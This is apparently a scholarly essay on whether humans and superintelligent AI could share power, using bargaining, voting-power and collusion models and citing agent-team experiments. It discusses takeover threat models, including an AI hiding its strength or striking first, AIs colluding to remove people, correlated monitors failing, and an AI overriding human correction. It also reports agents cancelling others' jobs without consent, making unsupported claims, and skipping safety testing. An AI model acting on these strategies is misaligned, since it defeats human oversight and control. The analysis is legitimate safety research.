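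Suppose the stakes are worth 1 per period and the winner of a war keeps them forever. Humans, the declining side, would win a war now with probability p₁ and a war next period with probability p₂. Fighting reduces their payoff by C, so a war now is worth p₁/(1 − d) − C to them.

If they wait, the AI can give them at most 1 in this period. From the next period it has no reason to leave them more than they could get by fighting then, which is p₂/(1 − d) − C. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d[p₂/(1 − d) − C]. Comparing the two values shows that no peaceful division works if

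(p₁ − d·p₂)/(1 − d) > 1 + (1 − d)C

If d = 0.9, C = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7, the right-hand side is 1.05. If humans' chance of winning is about to fall to 0.65, the left-hand side is 1.15, so they fight, accepting a 30% risk of losing everything to avoid a drop of five percentage points. If it is about to fall to 0.68, the left-hand side is 0.88 and a bargain is possible.

The stronger humans are, the smaller the drop that makes them fight:

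| Humans' chance of winning now | Smallest drop by next period that breaks the bargain |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7 percentage points |
| 0.7 | 3.9 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 6.1 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 8.3 percentage points |

Humans therefore have most reason to clamp down early, perhaps by shutting down advanced AIs and banning new ones. This gives the human share a reason to rise when it is already high, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument lacked. If humans' chance of winning fell by four percentage points every period, they would clamp down if it was above 0.69 and tolerate the decline if it was below. That boundary separates the path to human control from the path to AI dominance, although a clampdown can also fail and give AI all the power.

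An AI that foresaw a clampdown would have reason to hide its growing strength or strike first. The model also treats humans as a single player. In practice, the companies that profit from AI might oppose a clampdown, and each government might wait for another to act.

### Slower shifts and firmer promises

Salib and Goldstein call this danger the "Thucydides Trap", after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens. They argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. The inequality partly supports this. Suppose trade gives humans an extra 0.1 per period, and that war would end this trade. The gain is just enough to prevent war when humans' chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.65. If their chance were about to fall to 0.60 instead, they would need an extra 0.55, more than half of everything at stake.

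Another reply is to slow the shift. Salib and Goldstein would combine AI rights with duties. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons or political influence, and they might have to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI become uncontrollable, even if no harm had yet occurred. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely and keep extensive secrets. Meanwhile, people would strengthen their defences.

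A slower shift in power can prevent war without preserving the human share. If humans' chance of winning a war started at 0.7 and fell by 0.02 each period, humans and the AI would never go to war. But an AI that gave humans only enough to prevent war would leave them 83% of the stakes at first and 63% when their chance had fallen to 0.5. After 33 periods their chance would be below 0.05, and the AI could leave them nothing, because they would lose more by fighting than they could expect to win. To keep a mixed arrangement, the duties and defences would have to stop the shift while humans still had a good chance of winning.

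Enforceable promises would remove the cause of the problem. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own power so that their subjects would invest more, and he thinks a superintelligence might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share. It would need a way to make the limit binding. It might rewrite its own code so that it could not break the terms, if people could verify the change. The two sides might instead share control of cryptographic keys that can permanently disable some of the AI's computers, or other AIs might enforce the law.

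Humans would also have to accept binding limits on their own power. Governments have nationalised companies and revoked charters when it suited them, and an AI that expected to lose its property in the same way would have less reason to remain peaceful.

Trade and law would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein write that people would then be "dead either way", with or without AI rights. Their proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could include some superintelligences. They accept that such an AI might use its new wealth to grow beyond moderate power, but they think refusing it rights would make conflict nearly certain anyway. This defence relies on their starting game, in which attack is always the best move if AIs have no rights. If that game is too pessimistic, giving AIs property and contract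 rights could speed up the shift in power that makes bargains fail.

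## The view that many AIs can check one another

If several AIs of similar strength watched and opposed one another, any that tried to seize control would have to beat the rest. An AI too strong for Salib and Goldstein's bargain might therefore never appear.

People could keep a share of power in that world either as allies or as principals. As an ally, humanity would need only enough strength to decide a contest between nearly equal AIs. Principals, the people on whose behalf the AIs act, would need no strength of their own, because a balance among the AIs would also be a balance among the people they serve. In *What Success Might Look Like*, a woman called Alice has a company whose AI, SuperMind, works at a level she cannot follow, in an economy full of other superintelligences. She still controls the company, and her society still controls its destiny. The essay describes a goal but not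 how to reach it.

### What a small share is worth

Voting theory shows how a weak party can matter a great deal. Suppose two AIs each have a strength of 49, humans have 2, and a coalition wins if it has more than half of the total strength. No party can win alone, but any two can, so humans are as useful a partner as either AI.

The Shapley value, a standard measure of voting power, is a party's chance of being the deciding member when parties join a coalition one at a time in random order. The deciding member is the one who takes the coalition's total strength above 50. If two AIs have strengths of 49 each and humans have 2, the second party to join is always the deciding member. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. If the AIs instead have strengths of 55 and 43, the stronger AI can win alone, and humans are never the deciding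 member.

| Strengths of the AIs | Strength of humans | Humans' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 49, 49 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 50, 48 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 55, 43 | 2 | 0 |
| Three equal AIs | 2 | 0 |
| Four equal AIs | 2 | 1/5 |

Adding a third equal AI removes the humans' influence, because any two AIs can then win without them. Adding a fourth restores some of it, because humans can break a tie between two pairs. Humans have so little strength that they matter only when the opposing sides are within two points of each other in strength.

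The two AIs may not stay closely matched. Suppose each starts with a strength of 49 and humans stay at 2. If one AI grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the faster one is stronger than everyone else combined after four years. Greater human strength would not raise the humans' Shapley value, but it would make that value much harder to lose. If humans had 20, their value would still be one third with the AIs at 49 and 31. Human strength could come from control of power stations or chip factories as well as from armies.

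Even the case of 49, 49 and 2 is fragile. The Shapley value treats every order of joining as equally likely, but the two AIs may prefer to join each other, split the winnings and leave humans with nothing. Humans could then offer one AI 60% and keep 40%. The AI left out of that deal could offer humans half, and the bidding would continue.

If any two of three parties can together take everything, no division among the three is safe from every rival offer. A safe division would have to give each pair 100% between them, which makes 300% over the three pairs. But that sum counts each party's share twice, so it is always 200%. Game theorists call this an empty core.

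Endless bidding might suit people well enough, since they would be in the winning pair some of the time. But a winning pair could disarm the loser and end the bidding. The example therefore supports a lasting human share of power only if something stops the winners from making their victory permanent.

### A balance that merely arises

Competition can produce a balance that nobody planned. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the leading company has two strong competitors, each only one month behind. The scenario extends the situation at the start of 2026, when several companies were competing for the lead.

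The advantage of a month's lead depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one company's AI is a month ahead of two rivals, an AI's strength is proportional to its capability, and capability doubles every six months. The leader then has 36% of the combined strength and each rival has 32%, so no company has a majority. If capability doubled every month, the leader would have exactly half, and if it doubled every two weeks, two thirds. Growiec and Prettner expect one AI to dominate because small leads grow, but in this example faster progress gives the leader a majority even though its lead stays at one month.

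Boaz Barak's proposal of November 2026 needs aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones, so it does not rely on the two being equally strong. Mowshowitz reports that Barak would also use AI monitoring and control to keep people in charge. The aligned AIs would act on people's behalf, so people's share of power depends on those AIs staying loyal as well as strong.

An aligned coalition also needs to be strong enough to survive mistakes about which AIs are aligned. Suppose three AIs that people believe to be aligned have a strength of 20 each, and the misaligned AIs have a combined strength of 40. If one of the three turns out to be misaligned, the aligned side has 40 and the misaligned side has 60. To survive such a mistake, the coalition's lead must be more than twice the strength of the AI that changes sides. Five AIs of 16 each, against 20, would still lead by 64 to 36 after losing one.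 A coalition of many moderately strong AIs is safer in this respect than one built around a single very strong AI, provided that the AIs' faults are independent.

A rough model shows one reason why Barak's plan needs a limit on the speed of AI progress. Say that aligned AIs design defences, which take B months to build, while misaligned AIs are L months behind the leaders. Capability doubles every τ months, and an attacker needs k times the capability of the AI that designed the defences. By the time the defences are ready, the misaligned AIs have 2^((B − L)/τ) times that capability, so the defences hold if

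B − L < τ · log₂ k

If building takes 18 months, misaligned AIs are 6 months behind, and k is 4, the defences hold only if capability takes more than six months to double. If it doubles every four months, the attackers have eight times the designer's capability. In this model, faster progress does no harm if the misaligned AIs' lag is longer than the building time, but that would require a very long lead or very quick construction.

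Barak's earlier blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) argues that capabilities are still improving exponentially, and that the curve may be bending upward as AI helps to develop AI. It adds that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. His older post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) opens with the claim that AI safety will not be solved on its own. In a LessWrong discussion of that post, he added that some detection would always be necessary if most AIs were aligned and a small fraction were not.

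### Checks by design

A planned balance among AIs can include features that competition does not reliably produce. The engineer K. Eric Drexler has developed the best-known version. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) proposed thinking of superintelligence as a set of services rather than as a single mind with its own goals. He later described "open agencies", in which AIs with separate roles work on a problem under human guidance. Some would propose plans, others would look for faults in them, and people would choose.

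The obvious worry is that the AIs would collude. Drexler argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control:

| Feature of the system | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs that must take part | Few | Many |
| Effect of one refusal | The plan still works | The plan fails |
| Histories and goals of the AIs | Similar | Different, and sometimes opposed |
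| Communication | Any AI can reach any other | A few limited channels |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible to the others | Single and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared by all | Not shared |

He thinks that good engineering tends toward the right-hand column anyway. People who want reliable answers already have reason to compare competing proposals and hire critics with a different background from the proposers. If each participant in a deceptive plan has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, a plan that needs 20 participants has a 12% chance of staying hidden, compared with 81% for a plan that needs two.

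Having many AIs helps prevent a takeover only when the takeover needs nearly all of them. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a coup requires only a critical mass, which is easier to gather in a large group. Checking also works better when the AIs fail independently. Ten monitors that each catch half of all violations would together catch 99.9% if their errors were unrelated, but ten copies that always reach the same verdict would catch 50%. Drexler accepts that for some purposes a designer must treat many copies of one model as a single source of information.

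A small experiment shows that agents with the same input can make strongly correlated choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between services that had capacity for eight successful requests. In some groups all the agents received the same number, and in others each agent received a different one. With two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, yet the groups with different numbers did markedly better. The task did not involve monitoring, but the result suggests that designers should vary what checkers see as well as which company built them.

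Using diverse monitors might also prevent Mohseni's tipping point, which appears when the monitors belong to the population they watch. If the monitors came from other developers and were trained differently, they might continue to detect misaligned variants, which would then keep losing. But AI companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods, so models from rival companies may still share faults.

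Suppose that, in the voting example, no coalition can win without human consent. With strengths of 49, 49 and 2, this veto raises the humans' Shapley value from one third to two thirds, and the core is no longer empty, because neither AI can win without the humans. With strengths of 55, 43 and 2, the veto raises their Shapley value from zero to one half. The veto helps people most when they would otherwise have no influence, but it is also hardest to enforce then, since the stronger AI could ignore a veto that exists only on paper. A veto over something physical, such as the electricity supply of data centres, would be harder to ignore for as long as people ran the supply.

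Drexler claims only that some designs resist collusion, so an example of a design that fails does not refute him. Critics who think that all superintelligences would inevitably collude have to show that no such design exists, and he has seen no explicit argument for that. His case is strong, but the existence of a safe design is not enough for shared power. The design protects society only if enough developers use it, or if those who use it can defend everyone against those who don't.

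His argument is also mainly about systems that answer questions and whose inputs developers control. Companies increasingly deploy agents that work for long periods, message one another and share files. These agents have several of the features in the left-hand column of the table. Some readers who find him convincing about large, carefully built ensembles still expect that two unrestricted superintelligences would probably collude if one were set to criticise the other.

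Drexler would use such systems to prepare defences before dangerous AIs exist. Defenders could move first and commit far more physical resources than a later attacker, who could then plan freely "but with limited effect". One objection is that weaker systems would have to prepare these defences in the short time before someone built stronger ones. Barak faces the same problem.

### How AI agents behave in groups

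Experiments with current agents can show whether a group of AIs does what one of them would do alone, though they cannot test a rivalry among superintelligences. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided a programming job among eight coders. Each team ran on one of five Claude models, and its members shared a goal.

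In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, as the 95% target required, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that stayed within the budget could catch at most 14.

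Teams sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. In another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore could not predict a team's conduct from that of a single agent, or from the same team's record on a different task.

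Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to notice that it would miss patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to leave the problem to somebody else or explain it away. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing cut the gap to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news recommender less well.

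Some of the remedies resembled the checks that a balance of power relies on. The researchers had coders review one another's work, appointed separate reviewers, and told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder responsibility for the whole program's safety and authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

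Adding agents did not produce more care when no agent was responsible for the whole task. This is evidence that having many AIs does not by itself create checks, but it is weaker evidence against Drexler's design, because every member of a team ran on the same model and none had a reason to oppose the others.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is a closer test of the idea that people could hold power through AI representatives. It gave each user a separate agent, had the agents compete for a limited resource, and compared the result with a single coordinator that served all the users. It covered five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a full clinic calendar, and group bookings and food orders.

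Separate agents did worse as a group in every setting, even when they could message one another. The table gives scores for Claude Opus 5. The clinic score is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The scores in the other two rows are shares of the best achievable value.

| Task | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents after a fix |
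|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merging code before a deadline | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Booking urgent clinic visits | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |

In the budget task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In more than half of the Claude runs of the group bookings, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to identify the unauthorised cancellations and unsupported claims, and did not check the judges' verdicts against human ones.

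These failures came mostly from poor coordination, and rules could fix much of it. For group bookings, the researchers blocked an agent from completing a purchase until it had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this rule, the group honoured the user's request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran them without it. Appointing a leader to complete the purchase barely helped. In the clinic, giving every agent the same instructions was enough for the separate agents to overtake the coordinator.

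These results matter for the balance of power because people choose their agents. If one coordinator serves a group of users twice as well as separate representatives do, the users have a reason to merge their representatives, and many such mergers would leave only a few AIs. In the computing-budget task, the successful fix was a leader that directed the other agents, which also concentrates authority. The clinic and booking fixes are more encouraging because they improved results through common rules and left each user with a separate agent. However, Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces that arise on their own may have no leader or added guidance.

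### Would superintelligences settle among themselves?

Sceptics argue that if twenty superintelligent AIs could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people could keep them opposed to one another.

A shared interest in removing people is enough for the argument, even if the AIs want entirely different things. Suppose two AIs each want to run the world, and people have a 20% chance of shutting both down if the AIs wait. If people don't shut them down, each AI is equally likely to win, so waiting gives each a 40% chance of ending up in charge. If they remove people first and toss a coin, each has a 50% chance. This assumes that removing people is certain to succeed and that the loser of the toss accepts the result.

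The last assumption depends on the commitment problem also arising between AIs. An AI that expects its partner to grow stronger has the same reason to distrust that partner's promises as a declining human government does. Sceptics reply that superintelligences could predict one another well enough to make reliable deals, and that people would be left out because they could not make such predictions or give such assurances.

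Supporters of a balance can answer that AIs with unrelated goals have no special loyalty to one another, so two of them would ally only for convenience, just as one of them would with people. If some of the AIs cared about human welfare, even imperfectly, the most likely split might be between AIs closer to human interests and AIs further from them. Nobody knows which alliances would form. In the voting example, the same strengths leave humans with a third of the influence or with none, depending on who allies with whom.

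The ability to make reliable deals could also help people. Rival firms and governments often fail to agree on limits that would benefit them all, because each fears that the others will cheat. AI representatives might negotiate faster, consider more compromises and find ways to verify that everyone complied. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs together design another AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between their countries. An agreement that bound every competitor would remove the competitive pressure behind the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

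This reply needs representatives that stay faithful while they bargain with AIs more like themselves than like the people they represent. They must also reach an agreement before serving people becomes a disadvantage. Suppose a coalition of faithful AIs has 60% of all strength and a coalition that ignores people has 40%. Both could grow by 10% a year, but the faithful coalition spends a tenth of its growth on people and so grows by 9%. It would remain stronger for about 44 years, and would need to reach a binding agreement within that time.

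## The view that a superintelligence could limit itself

In the arrangements described so far, outside circumstances restrain the AI, either because it needs people's work, because it gains from trade, or because other AIs would stop it. A superintelligence might instead be able to rule no matter what anyone else did, but choose not to because it values human self-determination, meaning people's ability to run their own affairs.

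The entry *Handoff* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, defines a handoff as a group of humans giving AIs trust, decision-making or both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, distinguishes trust handoffs from decision handoffs. After a trust handoff, AIs could take over if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. After a decision handoff, AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them. A superintelligence that limited itself would involve a trust handoff but little or no lasting decision handoff.

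### Watchman, guardian and regent

| Design | What the AI does | What people decide | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchman | Blocks catastrophes and rival superintelligences | Everything else | Find and stop any dangerous project |
| Hidden guardian | Also helps people unseen | Whatever it does not quietly alter | The same, without leaving traces |
| Temporary regent | Governs for a time, then gives up power | Little at first | Govern the world |

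Tegmark's gatekeeper has a single task, and his protector god guards people while staying hidden. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed a system that would rule temporarily. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he imagined an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a large force of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to cede control of the world "to a more intelligent AI". Goertzel hopes that people would use the time to work out what sort of future they want, but on that wording they would regain power only if the successor let them.

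### Why AIs might hand power back

Cleo Nardo, who writes on AI safety, argued in August 2026 that a handoff of both trust and decisions might be reversed by the AIs themselves. Nardo expects well-meaning AIs to keep their first aims small. They would deal with rogue AIs, prevent coups and protect public debate from manipulation, and leave larger matters such as settling space until they understood human values better. Nardo gives four reasons why they might then return decisions to people:

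- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, perhaps because too few people had agreed to it or because the danger that prompted it was smaller than people thought.
- They have achieved their limited aims.
- They could go further only by becoming more capable or by working in unfamiliar conditions, and they cannot make themselves trustworthy there.
- Their values have gone wrong, or bad values are spreading among AIs, and they are still honest enough to step aside.

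Nardo thinks a superintelligence is likely enough to hand power back to humans that people should not dismantle human decision-making institutions in the meantime. The advice is sound even if a handback is improbable, because without those institutions there would be nobody to hand power to. But keeping them open may not be enough if their staff lose the ability to govern.

The worry about unfamiliar conditions is the most persuasive of the four reasons because it requires only caution. Stepping aside because its own values are bad demands much more of an AI, which would have to admit the fact it had most reason to hide. In all four cases, the AIs themselves decide whether to limit their power. An AI that wants people to do well may expect to govern better than any human institution, even at protecting individual freedom. It would then give power back only if it valued human self-government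 for its own sake.

### Why restraint might last

An AI that values people's self-determination has a reason to keep doing so, because it judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. Replacing that value with a wish to rule would leave people with less self-determination, so the AI would refuse. Goertzel adds that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and he sees no reason why it should hold for a machine built to pursue fixed goals. Self-limitation has an advantage over dependence and trade, which weaken as AI grows stronger, because a stronger AI should be better at protecting its goals.

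However, goal preservation protects bad goals as well as good ones. If an error made the AI value control slightly more, it would defend the altered goal as firmly as it had defended the original. The error would therefore tend to persist, whereas a stable equilibrium requires the goals to return to what they were. Somebody else would have to notice the error and be able to correct it.

Even if an AI preserves its values, this protects only what it values for its own sake. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) suggests that a capable AI might conclude that it should accept human correction, because people's trust would help it govern well. If that were its only reason, it would have no reason to accept correction once it could govern equally well without their trust.

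In *If We Succeed* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes another way to build deference, using machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, because an attempt to do so is evidence that its plan was bad.

A small extension of this idea shows how far the incentive goes. Suppose an AI has a plan that will either help people by an amount S or harm them by the same amount. It thinks the plan is good with probability p, and people judge such plans correctly with probability r. Going ahead is worth S(2p − 1) on average, and letting people decide is worth S(p + r − 1). The difference is S(p − r), so an AI that cares only about results overrides people as soon as it is surer of its plan than they are reliable. For a superintelligence that would be nearly always. If it also places a value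 v on people making the decision, it overrides them only when

S(p − r) > v

The table sets v at 1.

| AI's confidence p | People's reliability r | The AI overrides people if S is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

The range of decisions left to people shrinks as the gap in judgement widens, even though the AI's values stay the same. If v is zero, people keep no decisions, but if it is above zero, they keep every decision with stakes up to twice v, even when the AI is certain and they are only guessing. Whether that includes choosing a government or only household matters depends on the size of v.

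### Altered successors

A superintelligence would probably rewrite itself or build successors, and each change might damage its values. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* calls for techniques that would keep an AI's values intact through a billion self-modifications in a row. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing lasting damage, the values would survive a billion changes only about 37% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, they would almost certainly be lost.

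Goertzel avoids the problem by giving his regent strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. These inhibitions also lock in any mistake in the original goals, so he tells the regent to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misread those goals. He admits that it could misread that instruction too.

### What counts as interference

A superintelligence acting as a watchman also needs a line between protecting people and interfering with them. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes giving AIs an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, offers a written rule. Under this rule, the AI serves human choice, never substitutes its own, and never uses its power to back one person's choice against another's. It may protect people from coercion, because it need not respect a choice to coerce someone. It may not intervene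 for a speculative, distant benefit. It accepts legitimate decisions to shut it down, and accepts by default when legitimacy is unclear.

The rule is easy to apply to a kidnapping, but harder to apply to an election in which 55% of voters choose to disenfranchise the other 45%. Blocking the result would overturn a majority decision, while standing by would let nearly half the population lose the self-determination the AI is supposed to value. The ban on acting for speculative benefits is also hard to reconcile with a watchman's main job. A laboratory that might produce a rival superintelligence in ten years is a speculative danger now, and by the time the danger is certain it may be too late to act.

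### Requests for more help

People might ask a self-limiting AI to do more. Russell imagines machines that see people growing feeble in their care and "volunteer to stand back". But he points out that effort is tiring, so people might then design machines that are a little more helpful.

Rost describes how an AI with a limited mandate could gain power by lawful or popular steps. A legislature might give it a second task because it did the first one well. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, it might exceed its mandate and win approval afterwards because the action worked. The mandate's boundaries are also unclear, since controlling a pandemic involves travel, farming and trade. Rost proposes a constitution that is hard to change, crisis rules agreed in advance, and independent judges of where the mandate ends. Without such remedies, small transfers add up. A parliament that handed over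 5% of its remaining decisions every five years would keep 36% of its original decisions after a century.

When people ask an AI that values their self-determination to take over decisions, either answer conflicts with that value. If it accepts, they decide less from then on, and if it refuses, it overrides a decision they have made.

### Rivals and the need for dominance

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AIs that do not prioritize gaining power are likely to lose influence to those that do. A self-limiting AI would therefore have to stop unrestrained rivals from appearing. Such a rival could come from a government, a company, or what Russell calls the next "Dr. Evil", someone who deliberately removes an AI's safeguards.

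Stopping others from building a rival superintelligence takes a great deal of power. The AI must be able to monitor every laboratory that could build one and shut down any of them, including those that belong to a nuclear-armed state. Goertzel gives the temporary AI ruler he proposes surveillance and robots for this sort of reason, and concedes that installing it would require something like a world government.

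The watchman also cannot freeze its own abilities and leave everyone else alone. If the strongest AI outside its control starts with 1% of its ability and improves by 10% a year, that AI would catch up in about 48 years. For the watchman to stay ahead for Goertzel's 200 years, the outside AI would have to improve by less than 2.3% a year. So the watchman must either keep improving or hold everyone else back, and both increase its dominance.

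Goertzel's defence of his regent leads to the same conclusion. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, argued that nearly any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument mostly concerns AIs competing with others of roughly equal strength, and his regent would have no equals. If he is right, the AI can restrain itself only when it has no rivals, and an AI with no rivals already has the dominance it was meant to give up.

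A narrower task would ease the dilemma. Building a superintelligence currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so a watchman could guard only chip factories and large data centres. People could do part of the enforcement under a treaty, with the AI as inspector. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a rival needs, so the watchman would have to monitor more places over time.

### Is a master who never interferes still a master?

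If a superintelligence acted as a faithful watchman, people would write the laws, choose their leaders and run almost everything. It is still doubtful whether they would share power with it, and a dispute about freedom explains why. The philosopher Philip Pettit attributes to Isaiah Berlin the view that a choice is free if nobody interferes with any of its options, so that every door is open. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) considers a doorkeeper who could close any of the doors at will. People can then go where they like only because the doorkeeper allows it.

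Pettit concludes that freedom requires non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with a person, whether or not they use it. On this view, a Roman slave with a kindly master was unfree, and a worker whose employer can dismiss staff at will is partly unfree. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) treats freedom as a matter of degree, so any domination reduces it to some extent.

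A watchman leaves people almost entirely free by the standard of non-interference, since it blocks only a few choices, but it fails the standard of non-domination because it has power over everyone's choices. A hidden guardian does badly by both standards. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as interference, and a hidden guardian misleads people who believe they are free to choose something it will quietly prevent.

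Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the argument to superintelligence. He argues that a guarantee that an AI would never want to harm people is not enough, because what matters is what it could do if it wanted to. "The pets of kind owners are still pets", he writes. An AI that *could not* act against human interests would be different, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Even if someone did, the AI's fixed idea of human interests might stop matching what people actually wanted.

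An AI's tendency to preserve its goals creates a further difficulty for built-in limits. If the AI endorses its limits, it will protect them, but then its own will holds it back, as the kindly master's does. If it does not endorse them, something other than its will restrains it, as a phobia restrains a person, so it has a reason to find a way around them. The limits most likely to last are therefore the ones that leave people dominated by the AI.

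In *Freedom, AI and God*, the philosopher Morgan Luck (2024) replies that domination by the right agent might not be so bad. He notes that Sparrow's argument would also count against a perfectly good God who never intervened. He also imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation, and thinks it would be better to have an AI that could stop the destruction. Luck wants an AI that leaves people as free as possible but can intervene when that is right. It would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette but ignore one who scolded too harshly. This gives the AI a much wider role than a watchman's and makes it the judge of every case. Luck gives a reason to accept living under such an AI, but he does not dispute that it would dominate people.

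### The comparison with a constitutional state

Defenders of self-limitation can answer that people already live under states that could overpower them. Pettit himself accepts that a state strong enough to protect its citizens is probably strong enough to dominate them. His solution is popular control through elections, courts, a free press and, as a last resort, resistance.

Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that this only moves the problem. If citizens together are strong enough to resist the state, they are also strong enough to attack any one of them. He describes a Dalit, a member of India's most oppressed castes, drawing water in a village where everyone has come to reject the caste system. Only the villagers' convictions keep them from attacking him together, so by Pettit's test they still dominate him. Simpson concludes that everybody has to rely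 on other people's virtue. If so, relying on a superintelligence's virtue might seem no different in kind.

Simpson's argument damages Pettit's claim that institutions alone can make people free. But the risk depends greatly on how many people's virtue is involved. Suppose a coup needs 10 of 20 generals, and each has an independent 10% chance of turning disloyal in a given year. The chance of a coup that year is about 1 in 140,000. If one ruler holds all the power and has the same chance of turning bad, it is 1 in 10. Generals do influence one another, so the real difference is smaller, but with a single superintelligence, one will going wrong is enough. Several independent watchmen would be safer, as Rost suggests, though people would then rely on the AIs to check one another.

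Citizens can also judge what their officials do. Legislators can see whether a central bank has kept inflation on target, question its governors and replace them. Rost points out that these checks work independently, so a bank that explains itself badly can still lose its leaders. If the overseers cannot understand the agent they oversee, explanation, questioning and punishment all fail together. He thinks political theory has yet to work out what it would mean to contest the decisions of an agent so much more capable than its overseers.

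Rome's dictators were the closest historical parallel to the regent. In an emergency, one man received full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not change it. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost attributes the office's success to the dictator's limited advantage over other Romans, who expected him to step down and could punish him if he did not. Even after Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, a group of senators was able to kill him.

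People would have some power over a watchman if they could still disable it, for example by cutting off its electricity. But anyone who wanted to build a rival could then try to disable it the same way.

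## Whether power is one quantity

A superintelligence that acted as a faithful watchman would leave people to run nearly everything, but it could overrule them at any time. Such a world has no obvious place on a scale of human power from 0 to 1, because the human share is close to 1 if measured by who makes the decisions and close to 0 if measured by who would win a serious disagreement.

The claim that any arrangement in which humans and AI share power must tip toward one side is clearest if power is a single quantity. The balance can then only move up, move down or stay where it is, so if both extremes attract, there must be an unstable balance point somewhere between them. If there are two or more kinds of power, other outcomes are possible. A society could settle where people hold much of one kind and little of another, or it could move in cycles, as the numbers of predators and prey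 can. Anyone making the claim would then have to show that the balance tips for each kind of power, or that people who lose one kind go on to lose the rest.

### Trust and decisions

In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo published a distinction between trust handoffs and decision handoffs, which separates two kinds of power that a single scale combines. He illustrates each kind of handoff with a small example from his own work and a large one from *AI 2027*.

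In the small trust handoff, he let Anthropic's coding agent write most of a program. Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could have planted security holes without his noticing, and he trusted it not to. In the large handoff, thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 run in the leading company's data centres. Agent-4 is better than any human at programming and hacking, helps secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders and is designing its own successor. If it is less loyal than it seems, it or its successors could plausibly end up controlling the world.

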